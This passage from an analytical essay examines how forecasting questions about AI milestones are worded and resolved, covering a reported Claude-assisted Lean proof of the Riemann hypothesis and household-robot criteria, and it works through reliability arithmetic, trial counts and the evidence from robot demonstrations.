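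On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part above 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all other complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how closely the count of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula.

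*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". This wording does not specify how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), his attempt at a version for human readers had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

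Nobody has to read all this to know that the hypothesis is true. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
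- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checking programs, some of them by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Another danger is that a Lean author can declare an unproved claim as an axiom and build on it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compiled all 175,187 modules of the code.

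These checks settle whether the proof is correct, but they can't show who had the ideas, because the proof would pass whether Claude wrote it alone or Alpöge dictated every step. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that AI can help prove something no one had proved, on a problem that people had named in advance as a test. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do without direction, because Alpöge took part. It shows little about whether AI can choose good problems, since Riemann posed this one. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians still have to find out which of these the proof contains, if either.

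Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Tao had recently speculated that one might come with AI's help in 2050. In a later LEAP wave, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If a certified proof counts as a solution, that forecast earns a Brier score of 0.81. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the Riemann proof in 2035.

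Four Millennium problems remain open, at least in part. P versus NP is about whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns rational solutions to certain equations, and the Hodge conjecture concerns shapes that polynomials define. To solve the Yang–Mills problem, mathematicians need to make a theory from particle physics mathematically rigorous and show that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

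### One proof under different criteria

LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no, because nobody had published either the Navier–Stokes or the Riemann solution by the end of 2025. A forecaster who was 90% sure in September 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium problem within two years, and who answered 90% without checking Clay's rules, was right about AI but will get a Brier score of 0.81. A forecaster who thought AI would never do it and answered 0% will get a perfect score of 0.

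For the 2030 question, a qualifying outlet must publish one of the solutions by the end of 2028, and Clay must act promptly after the wait. A library of Lean code probably isn't such a publication, so the wait for the Riemann proof may not have started. There should be ample time by 2040. Alpöge's account seems to give the testimony LEAP requires, but the five specialists could still disagree about whether people could have managed without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. If he completes it, a specialist might say that people could have proved the hypothesis unaided. Another could reply that the criterion concerns the AI-assisted part of Alpöge's proof, which Masullo's success wouldn't make easier to produce without AI.

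Other forecasting questions set different conditions. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI system "operating independently" will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), also on Metaculus, drew 230 forecasters and at one point stood at 38%. Traders on Manifold once gave 27% to *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*. Another Manifold market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, requires only that experts agree the problem is solved, not journal publication or the prize.

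| Criteria | Result for the Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LEAP's, for 2027 | No |
| LEAP's, for 2030 and 2040 | Undecided |
| Independent AI and a journal paper | Not met |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | Depends on Navier–Stokes |
| "Solved by AI", as the market's author judges it | Probably met |
| Agreement among experts | Met, if applied to this problem |

The journal requirement may only delay a yes resolution, but the independence requirement could rule this proof out permanently, because later publication can't change how much Alpöge contributed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents have a stronger case for independence, though the forecasters would need to know what the coordinators did.

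The answer to isinlor's question depends more on which solution counts as "next" than on anything about Riemann. If OpenAI's September result counts, Navier–Stokes was the next problem solved, and the Riemann proof is irrelevant. If the objection about the outside force prevails, the next solution might be Alpöge and Buckmaster's later solution or the Riemann proof, which were both announced on the same day. The answer could also change if "solved" means recognised by Clay, because Clay may recognise the solutions in a different order.

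Traders on the "solved by AI" market had asked its author where he or she drew the line between an algorithm working alone and a mathematician using a computer for one step. The author answered that the market would not count something like the four-colour theorem, whose 1976 proof used a computer to check a long list of cases that people had prepared. Claude helped to discover the Riemann proof itself, so a yes seems likely, but the decision is the author's. The proof came before both the end-of-2028 deadline in the market's title and its closing date a year earlier.

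Wording closer to ordinary speech can also be ambiguous. Another Manifold question, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, describes the milestone as "a formally accepted proof". The Riemann proof is formal in the sense that a computer has checked every step, but it doesn't qualify yet if "formally accepted" means that a journal or Clay has approved it.

Question writers could avoid much of this by asking about the proof, the AI's share and the prize separately. A question about when the Lean community would certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have resolved on 21 November 2026, one day after the release. A question about the AI's independence could require developers to publish all human instructions, so that outside mathematicians could check them for mathematical ideas. Clay's decision would then affect only the question about the prize.

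## Writing a fair threshold for a household robot

Computers can check proofs but can't decide whether a kitchen is clean enough, so anyone who writes a question about household robots has to specify how well the robot must work, in whose home, and how often. Matthew Barnett, who has written several forecasting questions about robots, set out unusually detailed rules in the Manifold question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. The question's deadline is 1 January 2030, and about 640 people had traded on it by December 2025.

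### Barnett's criteria, clause by clause

The robot must first work autonomously in "a variety of residential environments". It has to get through doorways and hallways, cope with carpet, tile and hardwood, avoid furniture and pets, and handle glassware safely. It must also manage "multi-level spaces". If that means stairs, the rule excludes most robots on wheels, even one that does every chore perfectly in a flat. Barnett gives no number of homes, so one reader might accept two similar flats while another wants 20 homes of different ages and layouts. He also doesn't say whether the robot may practise in a home before the test.

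It must then be good at "at least 5 of these complete chores", from a list of six:

- cleaning, such as vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying
- laundry, including sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting away
- dishes, either with a dishwasher or by hand
- cooking, such as planning meals, preparing ingredients, cooking and serving
- indoor plants, including watering, pruning and repotting
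- pet care, such as feeding, grooming and cleaning up

If a chore is a whole line of this list, the robot can skip only one line. A robot that can't cook must then be able to groom pets and repot plants, although many households have neither. But if each activity is a chore, vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying make five, and a robot could qualify without doing any laundry or dishes. The word "complete" favours the stricter reading. Traders seem to have read it that way when the robotics company Figure released a new model in 2025. One argued that ironing was the only part of the laundry still missing. Another replied that a polished promotional video was little evidence that the robot could reliably do the other parts.

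Barnett also requires the robot to adapt to its users by learning a household's routines, following instructions about how to clean or cook, and responding to verbal and non-verbal cues. Barnett sets no numerical threshold for any of these. Suppose a robot starts the dishwasher at nine every evening because its owner once typed "nine" into an app. It has adjusted to the household's schedule, but some people would deny that it learned anything.

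The robot's results must be at least as good as those of "most humans performing the same tasks", and it must finish "within 500%" of the average human time. This probably means at most five times as long, rather than at most 500% longer. If people take 12 minutes to load a dishwasher, the limit is an hour on the first reading and 72 minutes on the second. Barnett used similar wording in an earlier Metaculus question, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, where a robot has to prepare meals "within 130%" of a professional's time so that the food doesn't go cold. There it must mean 1.3 times as long, because a cook who took 2.3 times as long would not be comparable to a professional.

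That is slow, but for many chores it hardly matters. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot working while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person and just as valuable. Speed matters more for cooking, since few people want to wait two and a half hours for a dinner that a person could make in half an hour.

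The reliability clause has the clearest number, allowing a robot with full instructions to fail at most 5% of the time "on average". A failure is an error that a person would have to fix for the chore to reach even a minimum standard. By this definition, a robot has not failed if it drops a sock and picks it up again, or if it breaks a plate and sweeps up the pieces. Barnett separately requires a low rate of damage, but gives no figure.

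In Barnett's threshold, "on average" could mean across all chores or for each chore separately. A robot that fails at 1% of its attempts on four chores and 20% on the fifth averages 4.8%, so it passes only on the first reading. Even a robot that passes on both readings could be a nuisance. If it does five chores a day and fails at 5% of them, somebody has to step in about once every four days. Buyers might accept that. Rivière and Denain think that reliability above 90% at folding laundry and cleaning would open up a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. A robot could therefore sell well without meeting Barnett's threshold.

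The last formal requirement is that independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes show "a high level of satisfaction among users". Traders disagreed about what this implies for price and availability. One suggested capping the price at the cost of hiring people for five years. Others answered that the criteria had no price cap and that people had already bet on that basis. One trader thought there could be no satisfied users unless people could buy or lease the robot. Another replied that a company could also rent it out or sell it to selected clients. A third imagined a laboratory robot that costs $1 million to run, with spare parts at $100,000 each. Under the written rules, that robot could count if somebody tested it in real homes and the residents liked it.

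Another Manifold question, *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?*, avoids this dispute. When a trader asked whether a dozen robots sold to billionaires as a publicity stunt would count as "commercially available", its creator added a seven-point definition. Any adult or ordinary business must be able to place a binding order for a standard model. The price doesn't matter, but a waiting list or a handful of sales to celebrities is not enough.

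Barnett will decide the outcome himself, perhaps with advice from experts. One trader called the question "very generous" because a single robot is enough, however much computing power it uses. Another objected that no company will build a robot specifically to meet the question's criteria, so the first one to qualify will probably have to be more capable than the rules require. Both are right, because the rules are lenient about resources but require a wide range of skills. Barnett could relax the skills requirement by accepting an excellent robot that nobody has tested on repotting.

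### How reliable each step has to be

A chore is a series of steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If a chore has *n* steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *s*, the whole chore succeeds with probability

*s*^*n*.

A robot that loads each item correctly 99% of the time will load all 20 items in a dishwasher correctly 0.99^20 = 82% of the time. To load all 20 correctly 95% of the time, it needs 0.95^(1/20) = 99.74% accuracy per item, or about one mistake in 390, which means eliminating about three-quarters of its errors.

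| Steps in the chore | Success rate at 99% per step | Needed per step for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98.98% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.74% |
| 50 | 61% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.95% |

The definition of a complete chore therefore matters a great deal. Folding one shirt might take five steps, while doing a family's laundry, from sorting it to putting it away, might take a hundred. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would just meet Barnett's limit on the shirt but fail to complete the laundry on nearly two-thirds of its attempts.

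Barnett counts only errors that need a person's help, so a robot can also improve its score by correcting its own mistakes. If it notices and fixes a share *c* of them, the chore succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]^*n*.

If a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, fixing three-quarters of its mistakes raises its success rate from 82% to 95%. A robot with fairly clumsy hands could therefore pass if it can notice that it has dropped a fork and pick it up. It can't do much about a shrunken jumper or a burnt sauce, so the same rate of mistakes is worse in some chores than in others.

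The formula is too pessimistic when errors come in clusters. One of Barnett's traders listed dirty sensors, worn gripping surfaces and worn cables among the faults that stop current robots. A dirty camera might ruin ten steps of one chore and none in the next nine chores. More chores then succeed than the formula predicts for the same number of bad steps.

### How many trials it takes to show 5%

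A robot that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95^*n* chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure. This chance drops below 5% at 59 trials. A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% therefore needs 59 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the tester needs 93 trials in total, and if it fails twice, 124.

Those numbers apply to one chore in one type of home. Testing five chores in three types of home, such as flats, houses with stairs and homes with pets, requires 15 sets of 59 trials, or 885 trials without a failure. If the robot takes five hours to do a load of laundry, the 59 loads in one set take about 12 days of continuous work.

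Good robots will often fail such a test. A robot that fails 1% of the time, a fifth of the rate Barnett allows, has a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. Its chance of doing so for all five chores, even in one type of home, is about 5%. A longer series that allows a few failures would be fairer to this robot but would cost more to run. Barnett doesn't set a confidence level and may accept one much lower than 95%. At 50% confidence, for example, 14 trials without a failure would be enough.

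The trials must also be independent, and 59 loads in the same kitchen are not. A robot might always work in nine homes out of ten and never in the tenth, perhaps because the dishwasher there has an unusual door. A tester who does all 59 trials in one randomly chosen home has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, although the robot's average failure rate is 10%. With one trial in each of 59 homes, the chance of missing the problem is 0.2%.

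Ordinary users could supply these numbers cheaply. A family that runs the dishwasher every evening would produce about 60 trials in two months, and results from a thousand such families would be better evidence than any laboratory test. But the families would have to report every failure. Testimonials, which Barnett's rules accept, often come from people who are especially pleased or were chosen by the company.

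### What other robot questions require

Barnett's cooking question has the same deadline as his household one but allows far fewer errors. According to Manifold's copy of the rules, the robot must cook at least 20 dishes from an ordinary cookbook, in at least three kitchens it did not see in training, with a failure rate of at most 1%. It may spend up to a week learning where things are and how to use them.

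A demonstration of 20 dishes is far too small to test a 1% limit on failures. Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 dishes without a failure. A robot that fails 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of getting through 20 dishes without a mistake and appearing to qualify. A robot that fails only 1% of the time would fail on at least one dish in 18% of such demonstrations.

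Barnett also wrote a question about the Coffee Test, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. In Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test"*, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee within 20 minutes. One success before 2029 is enough for the question to resolve Yes, but a published report must include the time taken, and a journal or relevant media outlet must cover it.

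*Will a human be created*, a parody meant to show the effect of reporting rules, let traders bet on whether anyone will document a human passing the same test before 2040. The price was 76%. People can obviously make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the 24 points short of certainty reflect the reporting rules, and perhaps the fact that the market was a joke with only 23 traders. When one trader asked whether a local news story about a burglar making coffee would count, its creator said it would, and was also willing to accept public security footage as the report.

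The best-known question with a robot clause is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on which about 1,900 people have made forecasts. Manifold's version, which copies the Metaculus rules, requires an AI that can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The same system must also pass as human in a two-hour test and do well at general knowledge and programming. One successful assembly is enough, and the question can resolve without one if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets all the conditions. A robot could meet the assembly requirement at a tidy, well-lit table and might still be useless in a home.

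A LEGO question sets a much harder assembly task. In Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox*, the robot must build a newly released set of at least 5,000 pieces from the manual, in one continuous attempt. A robot that averages one uncorrected error per 5,000 pieces would succeed only 37% of the time. Because the set must be new, the robot can't have practised on it, whereas the IKEA question allows training for the specific task.

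| Question | Transfer | Reliability | Time limit | Must be on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Various homes | At most 5% failures | 500% of average human time | No |
| Cook | Three new kitchens | At most 1% failures | 130% of a professional's time | No |
| Coffee Test | One unfamiliar home | One success | 20 minutes | No |
| IKEA furniture | Most one-person packages | No figure | None | Yes, at any price |
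| 5,000-piece LEGO | A newly released set | One success | None | No |
| Model car | None required | One success | None | No |

Most of these questions state that the robot must work without human control. The cooking question only implies this, through the word "AI" in its title and its references to the robot's training. A stricter version would explicitly ban remote operators.

Other questions define the milestone by a product for sale. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Learning new tasks is a demanding kind of transfer, but the headline doesn't specify a success rate or a speed, or require the robot to work in a home, so a robot that slowly learned to stack boxes from a video might qualify. Another Metaculus question, *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator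 be available* (2022), sets the price at under $1,000 in 2022 dollars, which makes it mainly a forecast of hardware costs. Its median date was July 2032.

Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) requires the robot to be on sale and to do one chore, changing a baby's diaper "reliably and safely" without help. The headline includes no failure rate, but parents would demand one far below 5%. At eight changes a day, a 5% rate would mean a failure every two or three days. The median date was July 2041, nine years after the same site's date for a general household robot. The 18 forecasters were very unsure, with the middle half of their probability running from 2033 to 2061. A threshold with many chores isn't necessarily harder to meet than one with a single chore in which mistakes are unacceptable.

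A question writer can also let buyers judge whether a robot is useful. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers robots sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Analysts can count sales without testing robots in homes, and a family that pays thousands of dollars presumably expects the robot to be useful. But a company can sell robots that depend on remote operators, or that customers soon stop using. The question also covers only humanoids, so a wheeled robot would not count even if it did all the housework in ten million homes. The estimate was 4.7 million when an earlier round of the question closed in November 2024, and 3.5 million in October 2025.

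Comparing a robot with people avoids having to choose a failure rate. Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* sets the threshold at the skill of a five- or six-year-old. The question writer still has to choose which children and LEGO models to use. A robot that builds as well as a child may also still be unable to load a dishwasher.

### How the wording affects the forecast

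In autumn 2025 several of these questions were open at once, so their forecasts can be compared without much interference from later news.

| Question | Site | Deadline | Forecast in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Test | Manifold | Before 2029 | 56% in November |
| General household robot | Manifold | Before 2030 | 53% in November |
| Robot under $20,000 that learns from video | Metaculus | Before 2030 | 50% in early November |
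| IKEA furniture | Manifold | Before 2030 | 33% in October |
| General household robot | Metaculus | Before 2030 | About 32% in early November |
| Competent cook | Metaculus | Before 2030 | 26% |

The 32% is an estimate, because the Metaculus household question asks for a date rather than a probability. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of a date before March 2029 and a 50% chance of one before April 2032. Spreading the 25 points between those dates evenly gives about 32% by the start of 2030. The probability on Manifold, for a question with almost the same title, was 21 points higher. Small differences in the rules may explain some of the gap, but much of it may come from who was forecasting, since the Metaculus question had 53 forecasters and the Manifold question had more than 600 traders.

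Comparisons within one site are therefore safer. Metaculus forecasters thought a $20,000 robot that learns from video was about twice as likely by the same date as one that cooks competently. The cooking robot must succeed 99% of the time in unfamiliar kitchens, while the headline for the learning robot sets no success rate. Manifold traders gave Barnett's household robot a better chance than the furniture builder, even though it has to do five chores instead of one. That may be because the household robot doesn't have to be on sale.

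Traders gave the Coffee Test a slightly higher probability than the household robot, even though the Coffee Test had an earlier deadline. This makes sense, because a robot has to pass the Coffee Test only once. But the gap is small for such different tasks, and the Coffee Test question had only 18 traders. In April 2025, a version of the question with a 2030 deadline stood at 80%, with 14 traders.

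Forecasts can also move a lot while the wording stays the same. The price of Barnett's household question rose from about 40% in August 2024 to 67% in January 2025, then fell to 52% in July and 49% in mid-December. One trader asked why it had not risen over the year, and another answered that people now expected AI progress in general to take longer. Large standing orders can also hold a price in place. One trader offered to buy 10,000 mana worth of "yes" shares at 46%, so the price could not fall below that until other people sold that much.

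The forecast for the $20,000 robot rose instead, from 42% on Metaculus in October 2025 to about 45% later that autumn and 74% in July 2026. Forecasters pointed to progress in learning from video and to the falling prices of Chinese humanoids, many of which already cost less than $20,000. But they noted that robots still needed human operators to teach them complex tasks. They also listed uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason to expect a yes, so some of the 74% may reflect a hope that the judges will be lenient.

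These changes don't show that forecasters became more pessimistic about useful robots while becoming more optimistic about cheap ones, because most of the fall in the household price came before the other forecast began to rise. The forecast for Barnett's Coffee Test question rose from 56% in November 2025 to 73% in May 2026, so the household price may well have risen in 2026 too. The difference between 49% in December and 74% in July reflects both the wording of the questions and seven months of news.

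The estimate for the general-AI question has also moved quickly. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* recorded it as April 2033 in February 2026, and by early December 2026 it was April 2030. The robot clause is only one of four conditions, so this doesn't show how much of the change was about robots. If the system must meet every condition, a consistent forecaster can't expect it to meet the model-car condition later than it meets all four.

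Some forecasts barely move because few people revisit them. In December 2024, the LEGO parity question had a median of September 2026 and a 25th percentile of June 2024, which was already six months past. In autumn 2025, the median was March 2027 and the 25th percentile was April 2025, also past. Some forecasters may have thought a machine had already matched the children without anyone noticing, but more likely many of the roughly 200 forecasts were out of date.

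### One demanding threshold or a ladder

Barnett's threshold is close to what people mean by a household robot, but forecasters may have no outcome to score until the end of 2029. Even then, a "no" could mean that robots did four chores perfectly or none at all. A question writer can instead set a graded series of easier thresholds, some of which robots will reach within months.

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which the roboticist Benjie Holson created in September 2025, sets thresholds in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. For laundry, the robot must fold an inside-out T-shirt for bronze, turn a sock inside out for silver, and put a men's dress shirt on a hanger and button it for gold. Each medal goes to the first general-purpose robot to do the task autonomously in an uncut, normal-speed video, in at most ten times as long as Holson took.

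Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half, but robots did nearly all of them in three months. He told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*) that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

But six years is still a long time when Holson's tests are nearly finished. He explains that a robot that succeeds in one video may fail with a different sock, table or lamp. His rules require only one success, and a company can keep filming until it gets one. Even a robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. Rivière and Denain report that one company's average success rate was about 52% on the tasks it completed, so it needed about two attempts for each video.

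Robots also didn't complete the tasks in the expected order. When Holson announced a harder second set in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, nobody had claimed the silver medal for pushing through a self-closing door, but the gold medal for pulling one open and getting through was no longer on his list of unclaimed prizes. A ranking based on one person's sense of difficulty can therefore mislead forecasters about which tasks robots will complete next. Holson admitted in the announcement that he was less confident in his guesses than before. The new tasks include frying an egg, putting a duvet in its cover and separating an egg yolk. He also dropped the ban on sped-up videos, joking that it was impossible to get companies to comply.

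Rivière and Denain define tasks that are broader than a single trick but narrower than those of Barnett's full robot. To water plants, a robot must handle pots and plants it has not seen before, though it may spill a little. To cook, it must make a sandwich, pasta and a salad, then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. It may take up to ten times as long as a person to fold laundry, but an average person must find the result satisfactory. These definitions require the robot to transfer its skills, though most don't specify a failure rate.

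A writer can avoid the problem of order by making each threshold include the previous one. The example below uses an imaginary forecaster's probabilities for the end of 2029.

| Threshold | Probability | Chance of getting here from the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A robot loads a dishwasher once in an unfamiliar home | 95% | |
| It does so in 59 unfamiliar homes without a failure | 60% | 63% |
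| It passes the same test on five chores | 50% | 83% |
| Anyone can buy it for under $20,000 | 20% | 40% |

The probabilities can only fall from one row to the next, so a forecaster who gives a higher number further down has made a mistake. The last column shows that this forecaster worries most about the price, then reliability, and much less about the number of chores. If a robot passes the 59-home test, the forecaster should raise the probability of the final threshold from 20% to 33% (0.20/0.60), even with no other news.

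Barnett's single question would show none of this, although it is easier to run. Holson needed only videos and some medals. The second row of the table requires 59 willing households and a company that will let outsiders publish its robot's failures.

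## What home robots can do and how predictions about them fared

To score a forecast about household robots, somebody first has to establish what robots can do. Rivière and Denain did this for Epoch AI in February 2026. They considered only autonomous robots, which excludes most industrial ones because those follow a fixed script or a human operator. For each task they looked for the robot that does it best, so a pair of arms on a table could count as much as a humanoid. They then put each task in one of five categories:

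- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and nobody has proved the core abilities even in a controlled setting.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of conditions.
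- Production deployment: commercial robots do the task well enough to have proved their economic value.

None of the six household tasks had reached pilot deployment.

| Task | What the robot must do | Best evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Fold T-shirts, trousers, sheets and similar items acceptably | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Validated in lab |
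| Tidy a bedroom | Put loose items where they belong, clear the walking paths and make the bed | Every part, including in new homes, but often not at the first try | Validated in lab |
| Clean a kitchen | Load and start the dishwasher, clean and store other items, remove visible debris | Separate parts, by different robots | Significant limits in lab |
| Take out the trash | Remove the bag from its bin, close it and carry it to an outdoor bin | Carrying a bag and dropping it in a bin | Significant limits in lab |
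| Water plants | Use an ordinary watering can on unfamiliar plants | The whole task, but with water on the leaves and floor | Significant limits in lab |
| Cook simple meals | Make a sandwich, pasta and a salad, and learn similar recipes quickly | A sandwich, and meat that people had already cut up | Early research stage |

The laundry percentages come from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Barnett's limit of 5% failures applies to chores, so a 95% success rate per garment does not meet it when a basket of laundry contains many garments. In a basket of 20 T-shirts, the robot will fail on one on average, and it will fold all 20 correctly only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. It will fold 20 pairs of jeans correctly only 0.3% of the time.

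DYNA Robotics has better results with easier items. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 continuous hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. It also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate. These long runs are much better evidence of reliability than a short clip, but only for items that barely differ from one another.

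Epoch AI puts the napkin robot's speed at roughly 60% of a person's. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one about every 100 seconds, so the estimate implies that a person would need about a minute for each. Most people can fold a plain napkin faster than that, so unless the fold was elaborate, the estimate is probably too high. Robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure are slower, taking about five times as long as a person on simple items. Physical Intelligence's robot takes at least ten times as long on jeans. An inside-out T-shirt takes about twenty times as long, which is twice the limit in Epoch AI's definition of the task.

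The ratings give a rough check on the prediction markets. Cooking and furniture assembly, which Epoch AI also puts at the early research stage, had the two lowest forecasts among the robot questions open in autumn 2025. The closest a robot had come to assembling furniture was at Berkeley, where one held planks of one type in place while a person did all the screwing. But Manifold traders gave Barnett's household robot about even odds. To meet his criteria, robots would have to progress from folding and tidying in the lab to doing nearly all the chores on his list in under four years.

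The kitchen evidence is also relevant to the dispute over the dishwasher-loading robots in LEAP's "slow" scenario for 2030. Figure's humanoid can already move plates, bowls and glasses between the sink, the dishwasher and the cupboards, add detergent and start the wash. It is roughly 40% slower than a person and doesn't handle forks or knives. Sunday Robotics has shown a robot that does handle cutlery, and claims the robot works in houses it hasn't seen. For the dishwasher part of the scenario to come true, one robot would have to combine these abilities and work in a few suitable kitchens. Bouchard was right that people shouldn't take this for granted, but it doesn't look far-fetched.

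### Why transfer is the bottleneck

Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle for household robots to be transferring skills to new objects and settings, ahead of speed or the reliability of any single task. Families buy new pans, move the furniture and leave a different mess every evening, and they won't want to retrain a robot each time. Warehouses are easier because a company can arrange them around its robots. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that works in an area without people, handles items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and calls for help when it can't manage one. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots like this succeed more than 99% of the time.

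Most demos reveal little about whether a robot could handle other tasks or places, because developers have tuned it for one task in one place. Physical Intelligence's robot can unlock a door with a key, but it turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it learned that particular lock. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 training demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messier version, even after 3,000.

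Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. One of Physical Intelligence's models can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company trained its tidying model on data from about 104 homes. When tested in new homes, it did nearly as well as a model that had been trained in them. This is good evidence that a robot can work in a new room, but nobody has tested whether robots can also handle unexpected conditions there, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto plates.

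The best hope for wider transfer is to train a model on broad data and then tune it for particular tasks, as developers do with language models. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with single-task models in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. The broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

This approach needs a lot of data. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to take ten times as much data as the last. Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market* (2026) puts the existing stock of robot data at around 100,000 hours, and reports that Wang Xiaogang, an industry expert, expects it to grow to 10 million. By Holson's rule of thumb, that hundredfold increase would be enough for two more steps. Nobody knows how much two steps would achieve. They might take a robot from one table to any table in the same house,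 or from one house to most houses.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, a much worse result than Epoch AI's laundry figures. Both can be right, because Epoch AI looks for the best robot on each task, often one that its developers tuned for that task, while an average over many tasks can include plenty that nobody has tuned a robot for. Long tasks also lower the average. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step chore only 12% of the time, an 88% failure rate.

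### Holson's challenges as a forecast

Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games were partly a prediction, because he tried to choose tasks that robots couldn't do yet but soon would. Some were completed sooner than expected, mostly by Physical Intelligence, which completed 11 of the 15 challenges. Its robot washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog-waste bag.

Holson had chosen several tasks, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, because he thought a robot would need force sensors to do them. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. They have a camera on the wrist, and the model can estimate how hard the robot is pressing from how the knife bends and the bread squashes. To teach a task, a person operates the robot remotely to record hundreds of examples. For most of Holson's tasks, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of this data.

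This was a real error about capability, and Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. But his rules rewarded the first success on video, and the robots' average success rate was only about 52%. How much a video proves depends on how many attempts the company made. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the expected rate is 50%. If the company may film up to *n* independent attempts and publish one success, seeing the video raises the expected rate to

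(*n* + 3) / (2(*n* + 2)).

If the video shows the robot's only attempt, the estimated chance that it will succeed on the next one is 67%. If the video shows a success from ten attempts, the estimate is 54%, barely higher than before the video. The video proves that the robot can do the task in that room, which is important if experts thought it was impossible, as Holson did for a robot without a sense of touch. But it is almost no help in predicting whether the robot will succeed tomorrow.

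Naming a day in advance and counting how many of 20 attempts succeed would be more informative. A robot with a true success rate of 52% would succeed about ten times, and would have roughly a one in 25,000 chance of succeeding 19 or more times.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Holson cautions that a product can come many years after a demonstration. Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If home robots take as long after the 2025 videos, working ones will go on sale in about 2040. Holson's own estimate of at least six years allows for much faster progress.

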